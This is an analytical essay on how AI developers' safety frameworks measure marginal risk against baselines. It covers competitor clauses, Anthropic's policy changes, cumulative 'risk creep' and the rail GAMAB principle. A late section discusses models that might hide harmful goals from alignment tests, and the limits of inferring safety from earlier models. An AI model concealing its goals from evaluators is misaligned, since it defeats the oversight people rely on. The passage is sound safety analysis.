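Suppose the yearly probability of a major biological attack was 1% before modern AI, is 2% with today's models, and would be 2.1% after a new release. The new model's marginal risk is 0.1 percentage points relative to today's models. It is 1.1 points relative to a world without modern AI, if the new model can do everything the existing ones can. The absolute risk is 2.1% with either baseline.

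In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) describe several baselines developers could use. These include a world in which the attacker has no AI model, the models available at a fixed date such as 2023, the developer's own previous model, and a competitor's model. In *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, Alaga and Chen (2025) sort baselines into two types. A pre-AI baseline leaves out modern AI systems, for example by assuming only the technology of 2023. A post-AI baseline includes the most dangerous models already available. Alaga and Chen reviewed developers' frameworks and found that companies do not consistently specify which type they use.

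### What the frameworks allow

Thirteen organisations had published a safety framework by October 2025. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of them referred to competitors' models, explicitly or implicitly. The table gives Anthropic's policy as of July 2026 and the others as of October 2025.

| Developer | Date of version | Role of other models |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | April 2025 | May adjust safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards |
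| Google DeepMind | September 2025 | May adjust security if public models with similar capabilities have weaker security |
| Meta | February 2025 | Treats a model as critical only if the harm would not occur without that particular model |
| Microsoft | February 2025 | Considers what a model adds to existing tools, including open-weight models |
| Amazon | February 2025 | Considers what a model adds to public research and existing tools |
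| Anthropic | July 2026 | May rely partly on marginal risk if it publishes a comparison with competitors |

The count of six includes Amazon, which is a borderline case. Amazon gives internet search as its example of an existing tool, and its wording can be read as excluding rival models.

OpenAI attaches the most conditions. It must "rigorously confirm" that another developer has released such a system, and judge that weaker safeguards would not "meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm". It also promises to announce the change, keep its safeguards "at a level more protective than the other AI developer", and share information that supports this claim.

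Google DeepMind's clause became looser during 2025. *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), a report from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, quotes the February version, which allowed comparison with widely available models that had not "demonstrably caused or contributed to severe risks". Under the September version, the only test is whether the other models have weaker security.

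Meta's test has a different problem. If two models could each enable the same attack, neither counts as critical, because the other would still make the attack possible. Williams and colleagues compare this to a worker exposed to asbestos at five mines, where exposure at any two would have caused the disease. Each mine's owner could truthfully argue that the worker would have fallen ill without exposure at that mine, but some courts would still hold all of them liable. However, it is unclear how Meta applies its test in practice.

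### Anthropic's change of policy

Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, allowed it to loosen its restrictions because of a competitor only in an "extreme emergency" and after consulting the government. By May 2025, the policy allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection. Anthropic reasoned that "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". If it did so, it would acknowledge the overall level of risk and "invest significantly in making a case to the U.S. government" for regulation.

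This was still an exception to the original policy's general rule, which, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, committed Anthropic to pausing development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place. Version 3.0, from February 2026, replaced that rule. Anthropic now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and does not commit to following the recommendations if other developers don't. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) explains the change as a response to a collective action problem, in which the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace if one careful company paused while others continued.

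Version 3.4 also makes it harder to argue from marginal risk. If Anthropic considers the industry-wide risk high and justifies going ahead partly because its own contribution is small, it has to publish a comparison with its competitors and explain how this affected the decision. If the argument plays a major role, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve the report. Otherwise the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy can approve it. Anthropic also promises to say when a model poses a significant absolute risk, even if its marginal risk is small. These are good rules for disclosure, but they set no limit on the risk, and they don't include OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the rival.

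Competitors can also make Anthropic's obligations stricter. If Anthropic has a "highly capable" model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it must delay development until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If all competitors with such models can make a strong safety case, Anthropic must match or exceed their overall protection, and delay development if necessary to do so.

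A single company can keep either commitment from applying, by being close behind Anthropic or by having poor safeguards. *Pariul riscant al Anthropic în plină cursă globală pentru inteligența artificială* (Dima, 2026) reports that leading American developers are often only a few months apart, and that Anthropic puts its lead over the large Chinese developers at six to 12 months. The requirement to delay because of a lead will therefore rarely apply. Anthropic can still slow down voluntarily, and at the end of November 2026 it announced an extra six weeks of preparation before training each new model, at least until January.

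### Twice as fast as what?

Whether a model counts as "highly capable" depends on another baseline. One way to meet Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is for AI progress to run at twice both the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest sustained rate it has observed without such help. Automation must also plausibly explain much of the increase.

Anthropic can only estimate how fast progress would be without AI, because its researchers already use AI. A small error in that estimate can change whether the acceleration reaches a factor of two. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 put the acceleration below two. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, calculated 1.97 from the figures in the report's private version, according to the same paper. If the baseline rate were 1.5% lower, the factor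 would be 2.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but considers it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. On 10 November, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold, based on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress. It has not said which models it means or how much acceleration it expects.

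### The case for a competitor baseline

The argument for comparing with a competitor's model is strongest when that model is open-weight. If anyone can download a model that gives full instructions for a weapon, a company that refuses to give the same instructions will stop few determined attackers. Protecting a model's weights from thieves is also less useful if the weights of an equally capable model are public.

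Safeguards also block some harmless requests, use computing power and take time to build. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that its safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors", as quoted in Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions*. If a safeguard prevents no harm, developers have little reason to accept these drawbacks.

The argument is weaker when the rival offers its model only through its own service. The rival can later fix its safeguards, or a regulator can make it do so, but nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI seems to reflect this difference. According to Williams and colleagues, it appears to allow comparison with open models when a company decides how to protect its weights, but is less clear about other safeguards.

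Even if a company compared its models only with open ones, its safeguards could weaken quickly. Open models are about four months behind closed ones on average, according to an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI cited in Hürriyet Daily News. A company that dropped each safeguard as soon as an open model caught up might keep each one for only about four months. The period could be longer for dangerous abilities, because the estimate covers capabilities in general.

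### Can a company assess its rival?

The company first has to know how dangerous the rival's model is and how well its safeguards work. Williams and colleagues doubt that companies can judge this reliably. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards in 2025, it had not yet established whether its own model needed them, and it would know less about a rival's model. Published test results may come from different methods, and outsiders can't see some safeguards, such as monitoring accounts after the fact.

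Even a fully open system can be hard to assess. Two groups tested the downloadable gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, using different data and policies, and found recalls of 24.9% and 89.0%. A company that wanted to justify relaxing its safeguards could cite the lower figure.

Such errors could undermine a developer's promise to stay more protective than its rival. Suppose company A blocks 95% of attacks, company B blocks 90%, and both have made this promise. A wrongly estimates that B blocks only 80%, so it relaxes its own safeguards to block 85%. B then wrongly estimates that A blocks only 75%, and relaxes to 80%. Each believes it has kept its promise, but both now block fewer attacks than either did at the start. With accurate measurements, A would have had to stay above 90%, and B would have had no weaker rival to justify relaxing. OpenAI's requirement of rigorous confirmation is therefore essential,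 but its framework doesn't explain how the company would carry it out.

### Does a second weak model add risk?

For accidents, the number of users matters greatly. Suppose a rival's chatbot has a million users and gives dangerous medical advice to one in 10,000 of them each year, or 100 people. A company with 500 million users gives such advice to only one in 100,000, but that is 5,000 people. If it relaxed its safeguards to match the rival's rate, the number would rise to 50,000, and the rival's poor record would not offset the harm to the additional 45,000.

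Deliberate misuse depends less directly on the number of users, because an attacker needs only one suitable model. But attackers may not know which model that is, or may lack the skill or hardware to run an open one. A popular service's safeguards would make almost no difference only if nearly everyone they blocked switched to another model. If 1,000 people try to misuse the service and 70% of them would switch to a weaker model when blocked, the safeguards still stop the other 300.

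Attackers may also gain from using two models together. If one is good at chemistry and the other at planning purchases, weak safeguards on both could let attackers do something that neither model could do alone. Williams and colleagues think models probably have such complementary strengths.

Loss of control over an AI system is a still harder case for the competitor baseline. If one model has a 1% chance of causing a disaster, a second with the same independent chance brings the total to nearly 2%. More generally, if each developer has a probability $p$ of causing a disaster, the $n$th developer adds

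$$p(1-p)^{n-1}$$

The risk each new developer adds shrinks as the total risk grows. If each developer fails independently with probability $p = 30\%$, the first adds 30 percentage points, the fourth adds about 10, and the tenth adds only 1.2, bringing the total to 97%. The tenth developer could truthfully describe its marginal risk as small. Real developers use similar methods, so their failures would not be independent. This lowers the total risk, but it also lowers the amount each newcomer seems to add.

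### Small additions and a rising total

Alaga and Chen warn that, with post-AI baselines, each model can look safe by itself while the combined risk becomes unacceptable. In an invented example, three developers release a series of five models, each able to do everything the earlier ones can and slightly more. The yearly probability of a catastrophe without modern AI is 1%, and a release is acceptable if it adds at most 0.5 percentage points.

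| Release | Developer | Yearly risk afterwards | Added to existing models (points) | Added to a world without modern AI (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 1.4% | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 2 | B | 1.8% | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 3 | C | 2.1% | 0.3 | 1.1 |
| 4 | A | 2.5% | 0.4 | 1.5 |
| 5 | B | 2.9% | 0.4 | 1.9 |

Every release passes under the post-AI baseline, although the risk nearly triples. Under the pre-AI baseline, the second release already fails. The Frontier Model Forum calls this industry-wide baseline drift "risk creep". No developer caused most of the increase, and none could reverse it by withdrawing only its own models.

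A limit on each release is also easy to get around. If a model fails because it would add 0.8 points of risk, the developer can instead release two versions in turn that add 0.4 points each. A yearly limit would prevent this for one developer, but ten developers could still each use up their yearly allowance, so only a limit on total risk would stop the gradual increase. Alaga and Chen recommend that developers state which baseline they use, disclose more about risk factors, and prepare to reduce the combined risk by the time it becomes unacceptable.

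### Problems with a fixed baseline

Nobody can measure absolute risk well, which is the problem with the simpler policy of requiring every developer to keep it below a limit. Catastrophes are rare and depend heavily on circumstances, so there is little data for estimating their probability. The 1% in the table is invented, and a real figure would be very hard to establish. Developers can more easily test whether people complete a dangerous task faster with a model than without it.

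A pre-AI baseline allows such tests but becomes less informative over time. The Frontier Model Forum points out that threats change for reasons unrelated to AI. If laboratory equipment has become cheaper since 2023, a comparison with that year mixes the effect of cheaper equipment with the effect of the model. A control group without AI also gets harder to arrange each year, because people have already learned from AI systems, and ordinary search engines now give AI-written answers.

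A pre-AI baseline can also prohibit a release that would make almost no difference to risk. In the invented series, an exact copy of the fifth model would add 1.9 points compared with a world without modern AI, and perhaps nothing compared with the existing one. A developer that held back the copy would give up its benefits without making anyone much safer. The Forum adds that a fixed standard could handicap careful companies and may be unsustainable without industry-wide rules.

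It seems best to use the two baselines for different decisions. A fixed baseline suits deciding whether a model has dangerous abilities, because those abilities don't disappear when a rival acquires them. A comparison with existing models can then help decide which safeguards would still be useful. Anthropic partly works this way. Its threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons depends on whether a model can replace scarce experts whom a team would otherwise need, for example in a world with only the best AI models of 2023.

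### The European rail principle

Other industries compare new systems with existing ones without letting the worst competitor set the standard. European transport regulation has a principle called GAMAB, from the French for "globally at least as good". Williams and colleagues cite Tchiehe and Gauthier (2017), who describe it as requiring that a new system be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art.

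GAMAB is also relative, so a regulator doesn't have to decide how many deaths are acceptable in absolute terms. But every new system has to meet at least the existing standard, so a train operator can't justify weaker brakes by citing a competitor's crashes. If tests were perfectly accurate, safety could only stay the same or improve, because the principle doesn't allow the small losses that accumulate in non-inferiority tests.

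The principle only partly applies to AI. A new signalling system usually replaces an old one, whereas a new language model joins many others already in use. Even if it were as safe as the best of them, it could increase the total risk by attracting more users. GAMAB also depends on the existing system being acceptably safe, which is far from certain for AI models.

The Frontier Model Forum suggests a similar rule for AI, under which developers keep their standards at least as strict as the current industry level and share enough information for others to do the same. The rule resembles GAMAB if that level means the best current practice, but if it means the weakest safeguards on the market, the rule would allow the decline that the Forum wants to avoid.

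### Inferring safety from the previous model

A developer can also use its own previous models as the baseline. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the company's models are very unlikely to have severe undetected misalignment, meaning harmful goals that affect their behaviour throughout. One of its four supporting claims is that experience with earlier Anthropic models makes such misalignment unlikely in the models the report covers.

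The inference is reasonable but weak by itself. Suppose that Anthropic had ten earlier models and none was severely misaligned. If the models were independent draws, the calculation behind the rule of three would put the upper bound on the chance that the next one is misaligned at 26%, or 52% if tests catch only half of such cases. But the models are related, which supports the inference if the latest one is truly safe, but also means that ten models provide less evidence than ten independent cases would.

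The greater difficulty is that the claim concerns misalignment nobody has noticed. If a model could hide its goals from the tests, its predecessors might have done so too, and their records would look just as good. Anthropic therefore also relies on deliberately adversarial training experiments, an examination of how it trained the models, and a direct alignment assessment. These are most useful if they don't all depend on the same tests. The report lists as a limitation that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale, and a comparison with smaller models would be least reliable if they did.

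Small differences between successive models can also add up, so it is safer to compare each model with the last one the developer examined thoroughly. Anthropic (2026) did something like this when it promised a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. This made Opus 4.5 the fixed baseline for comparison.

Version 3.4 is less clear on this point. Between its regular risk reports, Anthropic must publish a new analysis when it releases a model "significantly more capable" than all those whose risks it has already analysed publicly. Suppose successive models score 100, 104, 108 and 112 on some measure of capability, and a gain of ten points counts as significant. If Anthropic has analysed only the first, the fourth requires a new analysis. But the policy accepts an analysis in a system card, so a short one with each release could keep resetting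 the baseline, and no model in this series would be significantly more capable than the last. The regular reports, due every three to six months, limit how long this could continue, because they must cover every publicly deployed model, however small the latest gain in capability.
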